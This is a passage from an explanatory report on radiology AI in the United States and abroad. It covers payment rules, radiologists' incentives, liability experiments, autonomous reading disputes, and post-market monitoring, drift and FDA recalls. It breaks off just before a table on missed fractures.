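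The codes are also spread more widely across specialties than the devices. Discoveries in Health Policy lists automated analysis of eye photographs, fracture-risk software, eye tracking for concussion, heart-rhythm simulation, risk scores from electrocardiograms and several uses of scans, and describes the category as spanning ophthalmology, cardiology, radiology, neurology, orthopedics and cancer care. If developers simply followed the fees, the FDA's device list would be about as mixed.

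The timing also counts against fees as the explanation for radiology's lead. Radiology already had 62% of new entries on the FDA's list in 2016–2019, before the first hospital add-on payment for AI and when very few AI services had a price. Payment for mammography CAD may have persuaded some investors that imaging software could earn money, but it began in the early 2000s, and radiology AI grew rapidly only after deep learning arrived.

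The stronger argument that payment drives AI deployment is indirect. Hospitals and radiologists are paid for nearly every scan, so an AI tool that leads to more scans or faster readings can pay for itself without a separate fee. This argument fits the 399 authorizations for imaging equipment particularly well, because a manufacturer can include AI in the price of a scanner the hospital was going to buy anyway. It fits a stand-alone fracture detector less well, because the hospital pays $30,000 a year for it and saves only seconds on each X-ray.

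Pathologists earn a fee for each specimen, as radiologists do for each scan, and faster reading would help them in the same way. But they lack digital slides, and insurers have given laboratories little extra money to make them. Payment seems to matter most where it would have to cover the equipment that AI depends on, such as slide scanners and retinal cameras. In radiology, scan fees had already paid for the machines and the archive.

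Fees have a clearer effect on what happens after authorization. They helped make mammography CAD routine before anyone had shown that it worked, and a low fee probably limited the use of an eye test with much better evidence.

### Other countries, other payment rules

Radiology leads in Europe as well as in the United States, which suggests that American payment rules did not cause its lead. *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) counted devices from 2015 to 2020. Radiology accounted for 58% of 222 devices in the United States and 53% of 240 in Europe, where countries pay for hospital care in many different ways and few had a separate fee for reading a scan with AI. However, the same companies often sell in both markets, so a device sold in Europe may still exist because of American money.

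In November 2024, China's national insurance authority issued pricing guidance that treats AI assistance as an extension of an ordinary scan. A hospital charges the same price whether a doctor or AI does part of the work, and for now it may not charge for both. The hospital therefore gains from AI only if it saves labor or brings in more patients. Even so, most of the diagnostic AI that China's regulator has approved is imaging software, and much of it reached the market before the guidance, when hospitals had no national price for it either.

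Japan pays separately for some tools, at prices that apply nationwide. One is a camera that photographs the back of the throat and uses AI to help diagnose influenza. The government approved it in April 2022, and public insurance began to cover the test that December, at ¥3,050, whereas the American eye test waited almost three years for a permanent code. Since 2024, Japanese hospitals have also been able to claim ¥600 when doctors use AI to look for polyps during a colonoscopy and remove at least one. Medicare has no general payment for this use. Japan also ties its highest supplements for radiology departments to conditions that include managing AI software safely, so hospitals can earn money for supervising AI as well as for using it.

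Germany shows how a generous, specific payment rule can steer developers. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe approved health apps, and public insurers must pay for them. An app can enter the official directory for a trial year before its maker has proved that it helps, and the maker largely sets the price during that year. Apps for mental illness form the largest group. Many of these use little or no AI, but they serve a field in which Golshani and Joseph found no entries on the FDA's list. Programs that help radiologists read scans don't qualify, because patients must use the app themselves.

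The American company Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorization for prescription apps that treat addiction and insomnia. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 after too few insurers agreed to pay for them.

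## Professional incentives: who gains, who buys and who resists

An insurer that agrees to pay for a tool can't make a hospital buy it or a doctor use it. For any medical AI, it helps to ask who chooses it, whose income it raises or lowers, and who takes the blame when it is wrong. A hospital committee chooses the wrist tool, a radiologist works with it, and if a fracture goes untreated, the patient's lawyer will probably name the radiologist or the emergency doctor in any lawsuit.

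The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comment Letter Clinical AI Guidance* (2026), sent to the federal health department, lists department leaders, IT security staff, lawyers, and procurement and finance teams as the groups with the most administrative influence over these purchases. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) told the department in the same month that the organization buying an AI tool often doesn't receive the financial benefit. If the wrist tool spares a patient a second visit, for example, the insurer saves money and the hospital loses a visit.

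### A radiologist who earns by the scan

Medicare pays for a scan in two parts, one for the machine and its staff and one for the doctor who reads the image. It sets the reading fee mainly by multiplying the work units assigned to each kind of scan by a dollar amount. That amount is $33.40 for most practices in 2026, according to *CMS Finalizes CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*.

Suppose a radiologist works eight hours a day, reads scans worth one unit each and keeps the full $33.40 paid for each scan. Half of the scans are normal and take 6 minutes each, and the other half show an abnormality and take 14, so the average is 10 minutes.

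| | Scans read per day | Income per day |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48 | $1,603 |
| AI saves one minute on every scan | 53 | $1,770 |
| AI clears the normal scans alone, and other scans fill the day | 34 | $1,136 |
| AI clears the normal scans alone, and no other scans arrive | 24 | $802 |

The time-saving tool raises the radiologist's income by about 10%, or $167, as long as more scans are waiting. The radiologist keeps that gain if the hospital buys the tool, but loses nearly all of it if they have to pay $3 a scan themselves, which comes to $159 for 53 scans.

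Software that clears normal scans by itself cuts the income of a radiologist paid per scan, even when there is plenty of other work. Medicare pays the same for a normal scan as for an abnormal one, so the quick readings make up for the slow ones, and the software removes the quick ones. A radiologist on a fixed salary has less at stake, at least until the employer reconsiders how many radiologists it needs.

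Medicare also takes back some of the gain from faster work. In 2026 it cut work units by 2.5% for services not billed by time, reasoning that doctors become more efficient at them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment* cites the AMA's estimate that this affects 95% of physician services, and reports that further cuts are likely every three years. Four cuts of 2.5% would cancel the 10% gain from the time-saving tool and leave radiologists who never adopted it about 10% worse off.

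New payments for using AI could lower other fees, because Medicare's physician fee schedule must stay within a fixed budget. In its *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms* (2025), the American College of Radiology therefore asks Medicare to pay doctors for work with AI, but with money from outside the existing schedule.

### More scans than people to read them

Many radiologists welcome faster tools because they have more scans than time to read them. The number of practicing radiologists in the United States rose by only 12% between 2010 and 2022, although training positions grew by 33%, according to a Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology* (Hall, 2026) cites research in which the wait for a radiology report rose by 110% over the ten years to 2023, mostly in the last two. *Radiologist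 turnover has doubled since 2013* (Stephens, 2026) reports that annual turnover rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, which is a 61% increase rather than a doubling.

The gap between the number of radiologists and the demand for scans may not close soon. The American College of Radiology's *Crossing the Finish Line* gives projections to 2055 in which the workforce grows by 20.9%, MRI scans by 17% and CT scans by 25%. Elizabeth Rula, director of the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, argues that radiologists are handling more scans for less pay, and that AI may help but won't remove the need to check whether each scan is appropriate.

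Around 2020, a College survey found that 30% of radiologists used AI in clinical practice, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology leaders urge proceeding with caution with autonomous AI*. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a 2026 opinion article, puts the share at about half. The two figures may be based on different definitions of use, but an increase is plausible.

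Evidence that these tools save time is mixed. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott et al., 2024) reviews 48 studies of AI in real clinical work. Two thirds of the 33 studies that measured time reported a reduction, but the 12 studies similar enough to pool showed no significant effect in any of three separate analyses.

Drafting software has produced a clearer result. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a system that Northwestern University's hospitals had built. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds to report an X-ray with a draft and 189 seconds without one, a saving of about 15%. Reviewers found no loss of quality. A hospital that buys such a system would have to weigh its price against the time saved.

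The College told the health department that AI often increases radiologists' work in the short term because they have to check its output. Under the assumptions in the table, a tool that adds a minute to each scan reduces the day's readings from 48 to 43 and costs the radiologist $167, the same amount the radiologist gains from the time-saving tool.

### How the billing system grades AI

The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software for billing purposes by what it produces and what a doctor still has to do. The panel that maintains the codes revised the definitions in May 2026.

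- **Assistive** software points out relevant data without calculating a new measure or drawing a conclusion. A doctor must interpret the output and write a report. The wrist tool's box around a suspected fracture belongs here.
- **Augmentative** software calculates a score or classification that helps doctors manage the patient, but doesn't interpret it. If the wrist company sold software that estimated bone strength from the same X-ray, it would probably fall in this group.
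- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself.

The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a doctor accepts or rejects it. At Level II, the software acts on its recommendation unless a doctor stops it in time. At Level III, it acts immediately, and doctors review its performance and can intervene. This is broader than the usual meaning of "autonomous", which is that no professional reviews the AI's result first. A Level I tool that diagnosed a fracture and waited for a doctor's approval would usually be called assistive.

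Doctors keep some role at every level. Richard Frank, a physician who helped write the categories, says in the American Medical Association's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this outcome, but its categories leave room for autonomous services. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes that use the three categories, up from one in 2021.

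Other rules are more restrictive. Federal mammography regulations require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, and that physician must have read at least 960 in the previous two years. Medicare's reading fee covers a doctor's interpretation and written report, so Medicare pays nothing for software that reads a scan without a doctor unless the software has its own code and price. Discoveries in Health Policy (2022) noted that Medicare did not pay hospitals for outpatient use of an autonomous service that looked for fractures and low bone mass, although the service had a code.

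### The dispute over reading without a radiologist

In 2020 the leaders of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports their argument that such software should match the doctors it replaces, including in using the patient's context and noticing secondary findings. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may spot a small tumor, while software trained only on pneumonia will not. This objection has weakened since, because some newer products check a scan for a dozen or more conditions.

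RSNA raised the more lasting objection in its 2026 letter that many radiology practices find algorithms perform worse than expected on their own patients, and that performance drifts when scanners, software or patients change. RSNA still sees substantial value in software that identifies normal scans, provided that it misses very little and hospitals keep monitoring it.

In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology argues that only licensed doctors who could read the scan unaided should be the main users of imaging AI, and that autonomous systems should operate only under those doctors' oversight. It also suggests that if the FDA enforced such a rule, companies might no longer need to prove that their software improves doctors' readings. The rule has a safety rationale, because a user who can't read an X-ray will struggle to catch the software's mistakes. But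 it would also reserve the work for radiologists and rule out AI in clinics that have none, where it might help most. The autonomous eye test for diabetes could not exist under an equivalent rule, since the staff who use it can't read retinal photographs.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said at a March 2026 panel that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulations allowed it (Radiology Business, *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*). AI would read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists would review the abnormal ones. Katz expects major savings and wider access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a game-changer.

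David Lubarsky, the head of another New York hospital network, told the panel that when its AI gives a negative result for a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. In the American records Lehman and colleagues studied, radiologists working without CAD missed about 6 cancers in every 10,000 mammograms. Lubarsky's figure would be half that, but it excludes high-risk women, who have more cancers to miss, and a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear. The comparison supports a careful trial of AI-only reading more than replacing radiologists now.

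Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately cause deaths. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. In its *Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz on AI replacing Radiologists* (2026), the Doctors Council, a union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, asks managers to "value healers over algorithms". Nobody has shown that AI-only reading would be as deadly as Suhail predicts. The Swedish trial doesn't settle the question, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

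The savings from replacing radiologists are also uncertain. Suppose a hospital pays a radiologist $250 an hour and collects the $33.40 reading fee itself. A normal scan that takes 6 minutes costs $25 to read, so the hospital makes $8.40. An abnormal scan that takes 14 minutes costs about $58, so it loses about $25. If AI took over the normal scans and insurers stopped paying the reading fee for them, the hospital would be left with only the scans that lose money. Replacing radiologists pays off if insurers continue to pay for AI readings, if the radiologists bill for themselves, or if the hospital can't hire enough of them at any price.

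Vendors have moved faster in Europe. In September, the German company Vara received European certification for software that can report normal breast screening exams in 32 countries without a radiologist's review (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026). In the United States, the leading companies mostly offer drafts that a radiologist approves. In November 2026, Aidoc released a study of its drafting software on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays (*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). An independent specialist reviewed the reports without knowing which had used a draft. The study tests the radiologist and the software together, so even a good result would be weak evidence of how the software performs alone.

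### Who takes the blame

More than 38% of American radiologists have been sued for malpractice, a higher rate than in most specialties, according to a 2024 survey cited in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). Emergency and primary care doctors also add to radiologists' workload by ordering extra scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

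AI can make a radiologist's position worse in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was half when AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when AI had found it.

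Information about the software's errors helped the radiologist. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, some participants were also told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. (Lubarsky gave the same kind of figure for mammograms.) A third of the participants who were told this rate supported the patient, compared with half of those who were not.

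The order of work also affects how people judge the radiologist. Members of the same team gave 282 people a similar case in which AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had still found no bleeding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if they had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result. The workflow that looks better in court therefore saves less time, because the radiologist has to do a full reading without the AI first.

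Radiologists have a reason to agree with the software. A radiologist gains nothing by correctly overruling the wrist tool's false flags, but wrongly overruling one real fracture leaves a record that the software flagged it. Ordering another scan is safer for the radiologist, but Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests, and everyone pays for them.

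Doctors who choose treatments face similar pressure. Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI, because courts favor standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2020 experiment with American adults, found otherwise. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

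When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who followed it an average rating of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting it (5.16) and rejecting it (5.03) were nearly the same. German physicians also gave lower ratings to doctors who rejected standard advice. Their views matter because German courts rely on medical experts, not juries.

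All these participants read short written cases and answered alone, while real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another. Most real claims never reach a jury. Still, the experiments consistently indicate that liability is unlikely to stop doctors from using AI and may push them to follow its advice.

Developers also benefit when a doctor makes the final decision, because they can usually leave most of the liability risk with the doctor. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the law in the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for mistakes in AI-assisted care. By contrast, under AMA policy, developers of autonomous products should accept liability, and the maker of the diabetic eye test carries malpractice insurance for its software's results.

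### What companies pay doctors

Companies can also influence the choice of a tool by paying the doctors who might use it. American law requires device makers to report such payments, from consulting fees to lunches. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* matched these reports to the FDA's AI list and found $59.3 million in payments to 46,315 clinicians between 2017 and 2023. The annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, but was only about 1% of all device payments in 2023. Nearly all recipients had accepted food or drink, and payments were uneven across specialties.

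| Specialty | AI-related payments | Medicare doctors who received any |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | $7.7 million | 30.9% |
| Cardiac electrophysiology (heart rhythm) | $7.3 million | 74.9% |
| Cardiology | $6.6 million | 34.4% |
| Diagnostic radiology | $5.1 million | 7.6% |

Radiology has about three quarters of the AI devices but received less than a tenth of the money companies paid to doctors. This is probably because heart specialists and surgeons often choose their own catheters and surgical systems, so a company gains by winning over individual doctors. Companies selling stand-alone radiology software usually have to persuade a committee. Biosense Webster made 82.5% of the payments to heart-rhythm specialists.

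The study has no data on which devices doctors used, so it can't show whether the payments affected that choice. The researchers also couldn't assign 14.7% of the money to a specialty, and they left out about $60 million in research payments, which often go to institutions. Even if all the unassigned money had gone to radiologists, they would have received less than a quarter of the total, so payments to doctors are a poor explanation for radiology's lead.

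### Incentives and the form AI takes

The other incentives aren't unique to radiology either. Pathologists have the same reason to want faster reading, yet their specialty has little authorized AI. Staff shortages are also common, and AuntMinnie's report on the Yale study cites a projected shortage of 86,000 American physicians across all specialties by 2036. Cardiologists share radiologists' preference for assistive AI. Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiology groups to Trump administration* reports that the American College of Cardiology told the administration that the health system isn't ready for autonomous AI and that the clinician should remain responsible.

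Incentives are better at explaining why most medical AI assists a doctor. An assistive tool leaves the reading fee, the signed report and most of the liability where they were, so few people with the power to block it have a strong reason to. Autonomous software has advanced where the buyer doesn't depend on reading fees. The diabetic eye test is for primary care offices, which weren't already earning money from retinal exams. Vara's software is for breast screening in Europe, where many programs, like Sweden's, could save money on second readings.

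A simpler explanation for assistive AI is that the software wasn't accurate enough to work alone. For most of the past decade, accuracy and incentives both favored keeping a doctor involved, so it's impossible to tell from the record which mattered more. Accuracy may no longer require a doctor in easy cases such as normal mammograms. If American radiologists and hospitals still earn a fee only when a doctor reads the scan, they have a financial reason to keep doctors reading normal scans even after software can clear them just as safely.

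## Oversight of cleared tools: what is tested, monitored and missed

A radiologist who signs every report is also the main check on the software behind it, but much of what makes that check work is outside the radiologist's control. Oversight readiness means that people can detect an error, attribute it to the AI, and correct or stop the tool. These depend on a fourth part, evidence gathered before the tool is sold, because a hospital that doesn't know the expected error rate can't tell when the tool has become worse.

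Radiology should do well on all four. In the 1990s the FDA began reviewing software that marks mammograms, long before most specialties had any AI to review. Radiology researchers developed the reader study, in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. The specialty also has registries that pool results from many hospitals.

### Evidence before sale

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 devices the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three of these trials mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Three of 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices.

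The method understates how much testing was done. The team used software to find trial registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, and searched a database of medical papers for device names. This search would miss a trial that the company never registered, or one that began after clearance and appeared under a different product name. Sivakumar and colleagues found prospective testing for 33 of 717 radiology devices. The figure of three therefore reflects registration more than testing. The team also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices are worse than others.

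Two other reviews used the summaries of FDA-authorized devices to count studies of any kind. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices authorized by July 2023. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices authorized up to August 2024.

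| Review | Devices | What the team looked for | Devices that had it | Randomized trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | A stated study design | 368 (53.3%) | 6 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | A clinical performance study | 505 (55.9%) | 12 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | A registered prospective trial | 34 (2.5%) | Not given |

The first two percentages are close, but they don't confirm each other, because both teams used the same FDA documents and mostly the same devices. They also defined a study differently, since Windecker and colleagues could find no stated design for 259 of their 505. The true share with some clinical testing could be higher, because a company may have sent the FDA a study that the public summary leaves out. But 218 summaries state explicitly that the company had done no such study.

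The studies were also small, with a median of 300 participants among the summaries that gave a number. If the wrist company tested 300 X-rays, 30 of which showed fractures, and its tool found 27 of them, the measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. A hospital that later saw 80% in its own patients couldn't tell whether the tool had become worse or had never been as good as the company thought.

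### Why a tool gets worse after installation

Most cleared models are fixed. The wrist tool applies the same calculation to every X-ray until the company issues a new version, but its performance can change as the hospital around it changes. This is called performance drift. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data and equipment among the causes, and adds that the way people use the software can also affect performance.

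Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images have sharper edges, or a children's clinic opens next door and the tool receives X-rays of growing bones, which were rare in its training data. In concept drift, the link between the input and the right answer changes. If the hospital's radiologists began to report as fractures tiny chips of bone that they used to ignore, the same X-ray would have a different correct answer.

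Drift occurs in deployed systems. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of how AI errors reach patients, cites a risk model used across the Veterans Health Administration whose alerts became less reliable over time. It also cites a model for predicting kidney injury that drifted unevenly and improved after its developers updated it. Neither model reads images, and good measurements of how fast imaging tools drift in ordinary hospitals are hard to find.

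### How a hospital could notice

Suppose the new X-ray machine lowers the wrist tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The hospital takes 10,000 wrist X-rays a year, and one in ten shows a fracture, so the tool now misses about 200 fractures a year instead of 100. The hospital could look for the change in three ways.

| Monthly check | Before | After | Normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tool's flags | 112 | 104 | About 10 either way |
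| Re-read 100 unflagged X-rays | 1 missed fracture | 2 missed fractures | About 1 either way |
| Compare flags with radiologists' reports | 75 of 83 fractures flagged | 67 of 83 fractures flagged | About 3 either way |

Counting flags takes almost no effort, but the drop in flags is smaller than the usual month-to-month variation, and extra fractures in an icy January could hide it. Re-reading a random sample uses the best evidence, but 100 X-rays contain too few missed fractures to show a trend quickly. Comparing the flags with the reports would reveal the problem within a month or two. Software can read the reports, as it does when researchers extract labels for training.

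The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry applies this last method across hospitals. Participating sites send in the software's results with information from the matching reports, and each can compare its figures with other sites'. A registry can also reveal patterns that one hospital can't detect alone, such as a tool that does badly on one manufacturer's machines.

Comparing the tool's flags with radiologists' reports has a serious weakness. If radiologists see the flags before writing their reports and trust them, they will tend to miss the fractures that the tool missed. Those fractures never enter the reports, so the tool appears to be doing well. A hospital can avoid this by having radiologists read some X-rays without the tool, but this reduces the time the tool saves.

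The best example of pooled records revealing what individual hospitals had missed is in breast screening. Lehman and colleagues' comparison found no benefit from computer-aided detection, 17 years after the FDA approved the first system.

Having a radiologist re-read 100 X-rays a month to check the tool costs a hospital about $5,000 a year at $250 an hour. That is a sixth of the tool's $30,000 price, not counting software or data staff. A hospital with 1,000 wrist X-rays a year would pay the same for a tenth as many patients, and it would need far longer to collect enough fractures to notice a change in the tool's performance. Medicare's separate fees cover running software but not checking it afterwards. Japan is an exception in linking some radiology payments to safe management of AI.

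In Europe, the law makes the software's manufacturer responsible for surveillance after sale, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology. But the hospital has the scans and reports. In the society's survey, only 29% of those using AI devices said they were familiar with the rules on devices and surveillance.

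### Harm reports and the problem of blame

The FDA learns about problems after sale mainly from MAUDE, a database of adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Reporting is optional for doctors and patients.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 cleared AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. The FDA category that covers stroke alerts and other triage software had two reports. Lin and colleagues searched the same database for 691 devices and found 489 reports, on 36 devices. The totals depend heavily on how researchers match reports to products. This matching is laborious because device coding systems have no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the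 way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Two reports can't mean that triage software made only two mistakes. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten when it is working as intended, so a missed clot isn't obviously a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is plainly wrong, but no single case would show that, and MAUDE collects single cases.

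Even the reports that exist rarely allow anyone to assign blame. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't say whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. In one case from 2019, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries gave a patient a negative result, and the patient later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The report counted as an injury, but the manufacturer investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts rather than to the software. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, and in each report the family either said that the death was unrelated or gave no sign that the meter was involved.

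Many problems never reach the database. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of such reports, lists the usual reasons that harms from medical devices in general go unreported: staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where nobody reports such harms. A doctor who stops opening the wrist tool's results because they are useless also has no malfunction to report.

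Errors are easier to investigate in radiology because the archive keeps the X-ray. An investigator can run the same image through the same version of the tool and see what it produced, if the hospital recorded the version and the company kept a copy. A sepsis score is much harder to reproduce because it depends on a patient record that changed by the hour. Radiology's advantage is weakest for AI inside scanners, which Alshahrani notes may be less visible to users than stand-alone software. If noise removal smooths away a faint fracture line, the radiologist sees what looks like a healthy wrist and has no reason to suspect the machine.

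### Who can correct or withdraw a tool

The hospital can switch off the wrist tool the same day, but it usually can't repair the tool because the company owns the model. The FDA can press a company to act, but companies start most recalls themselves. A recall often means correcting the product while it stays in use.

Windecker and colleagues found that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%) by August 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also analyzed these devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found a median of 458 days between authorization and recall. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) only three months after the August 2024 count. The 47 extra devices can hardly account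 for 17 extra recalls, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

Some of these recalls may involve the kind of error that the wrist tool would make. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls, and manufacturers attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors, a broad group that would include missed fractures. But in the set of 903, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Lin and colleagues list examples for 40 recalled devices, including a faulty lock, grease that left marks on head scans, and images that appeared under the wrong patient. Only one of the examples is a recall because the software's sensitivity was too low. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and a company would normally fix a model that had drifted with such an update.

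Recall data don't establish that better testing prevents recalls. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices they had not studied clinically and 2.6% of those they had. Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for factors such as specialty and type of company. They didn't adjust for hardware, though, and a new scanner is less likely to need a clinical study and more likely to have a part that breaks. After accounting for hardware, Ren and colleagues found that devices whose summaries didn't mention a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with one, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

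Repairing a model can also be slow, because a company that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k), and the median review in radiology took 127 days. In that time, the hospital with the new X-ray machine would have about 35 more unflagged fractures than before.

A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid the wait. In its application, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks of the changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The wrist company might get permission to retrain on images from new machines as long as the tool still finds 90% of fractures in a fixed test set, but it couldn't use the plan to start reading ankles. Alshahrani dates the FDA's final guidance on such plans to December 2024, with an update in August 2025.

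These plans speed up correction but not detection, since the company still has to learn that something is wrong. They may also add to the hospital's work. A new version can do better on the company's test set but worse on one hospital's patients, so the hospital has to repeat its own checks. Updates are already common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of authorized radiology AI devices had changed software version.

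The FDA's work on monitoring is at an earlier stage. In its 2025 request for comment, the agency acknowledged that companies mostly test AI devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave in a changing hospital. It asked what hospitals and companies measure, what prompts them to investigate and what obstacles they face, and said the document proposed no policy. Separate draft guidance from January 2025 covers a device's whole life and, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, recommends when companies should describe their monitoring plans to the FDA. The final version is on the B-list, the lower of two priority groups on the FDA's guidance agenda.

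In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it also asked about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposed risk scale, which combines how independently a device acts with how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach but wants it refined.

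### The reader behind the tool

Clearance was never meant to prove that patients benefit, since a 510(k) requires only equivalence to an earlier device. It is unreasonable to expect outcome trials for all 1,357 devices, because many are scanners and nobody expects proof that a new CT scanner reduces deaths. Abulibdeh and colleagues themselves say that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA is failing at its job. Someone else therefore has to establish benefit, but a hospital committee considering a $30,000 product is unlikely to run a trial.

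Another defense of assistive tools is that a professional supervises them. *AI in imaging*, an article on regulation, argues that companies limit the risks of AI devices by specifying that experts must supervise their use, often alongside normal practice. This defense depends on those experts noticing when the software is wrong.

Experiments suggest that clinicians often don't catch an AI tool's mistakes. A review by Sebin and Karaman Sebin describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them images that explained the AI's reasoning did not significantly help. The review also cites experiments in which wrong suggestions misled people reading mammograms and brain scans. Participants in these studies know that no patient will suffer, which may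 make them less careful than they would be at work.

Evidence from practice is mixed. American radiologists who read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection caught fewer cancers with it. At 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, reviewers examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had a language model's advice, and judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115. Clinicians let 67 of those recommendations, more than half, into the final notes. The reviewers also found 118 visits in which the AI's help fully removed an existing risk. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its researchers attributed no serious harm to the AI.

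The number of fractures missed with the wrist tool depends largely on how closely the radiologist looks at X-rays the tool hasn't flagged. Suppose the radiologist finds 90% of fractures without the tool, and always confirms a fracture that the tool has flagged. The table shows how many of the year's 1,000 fractures the tool and the radiologist would both miss.

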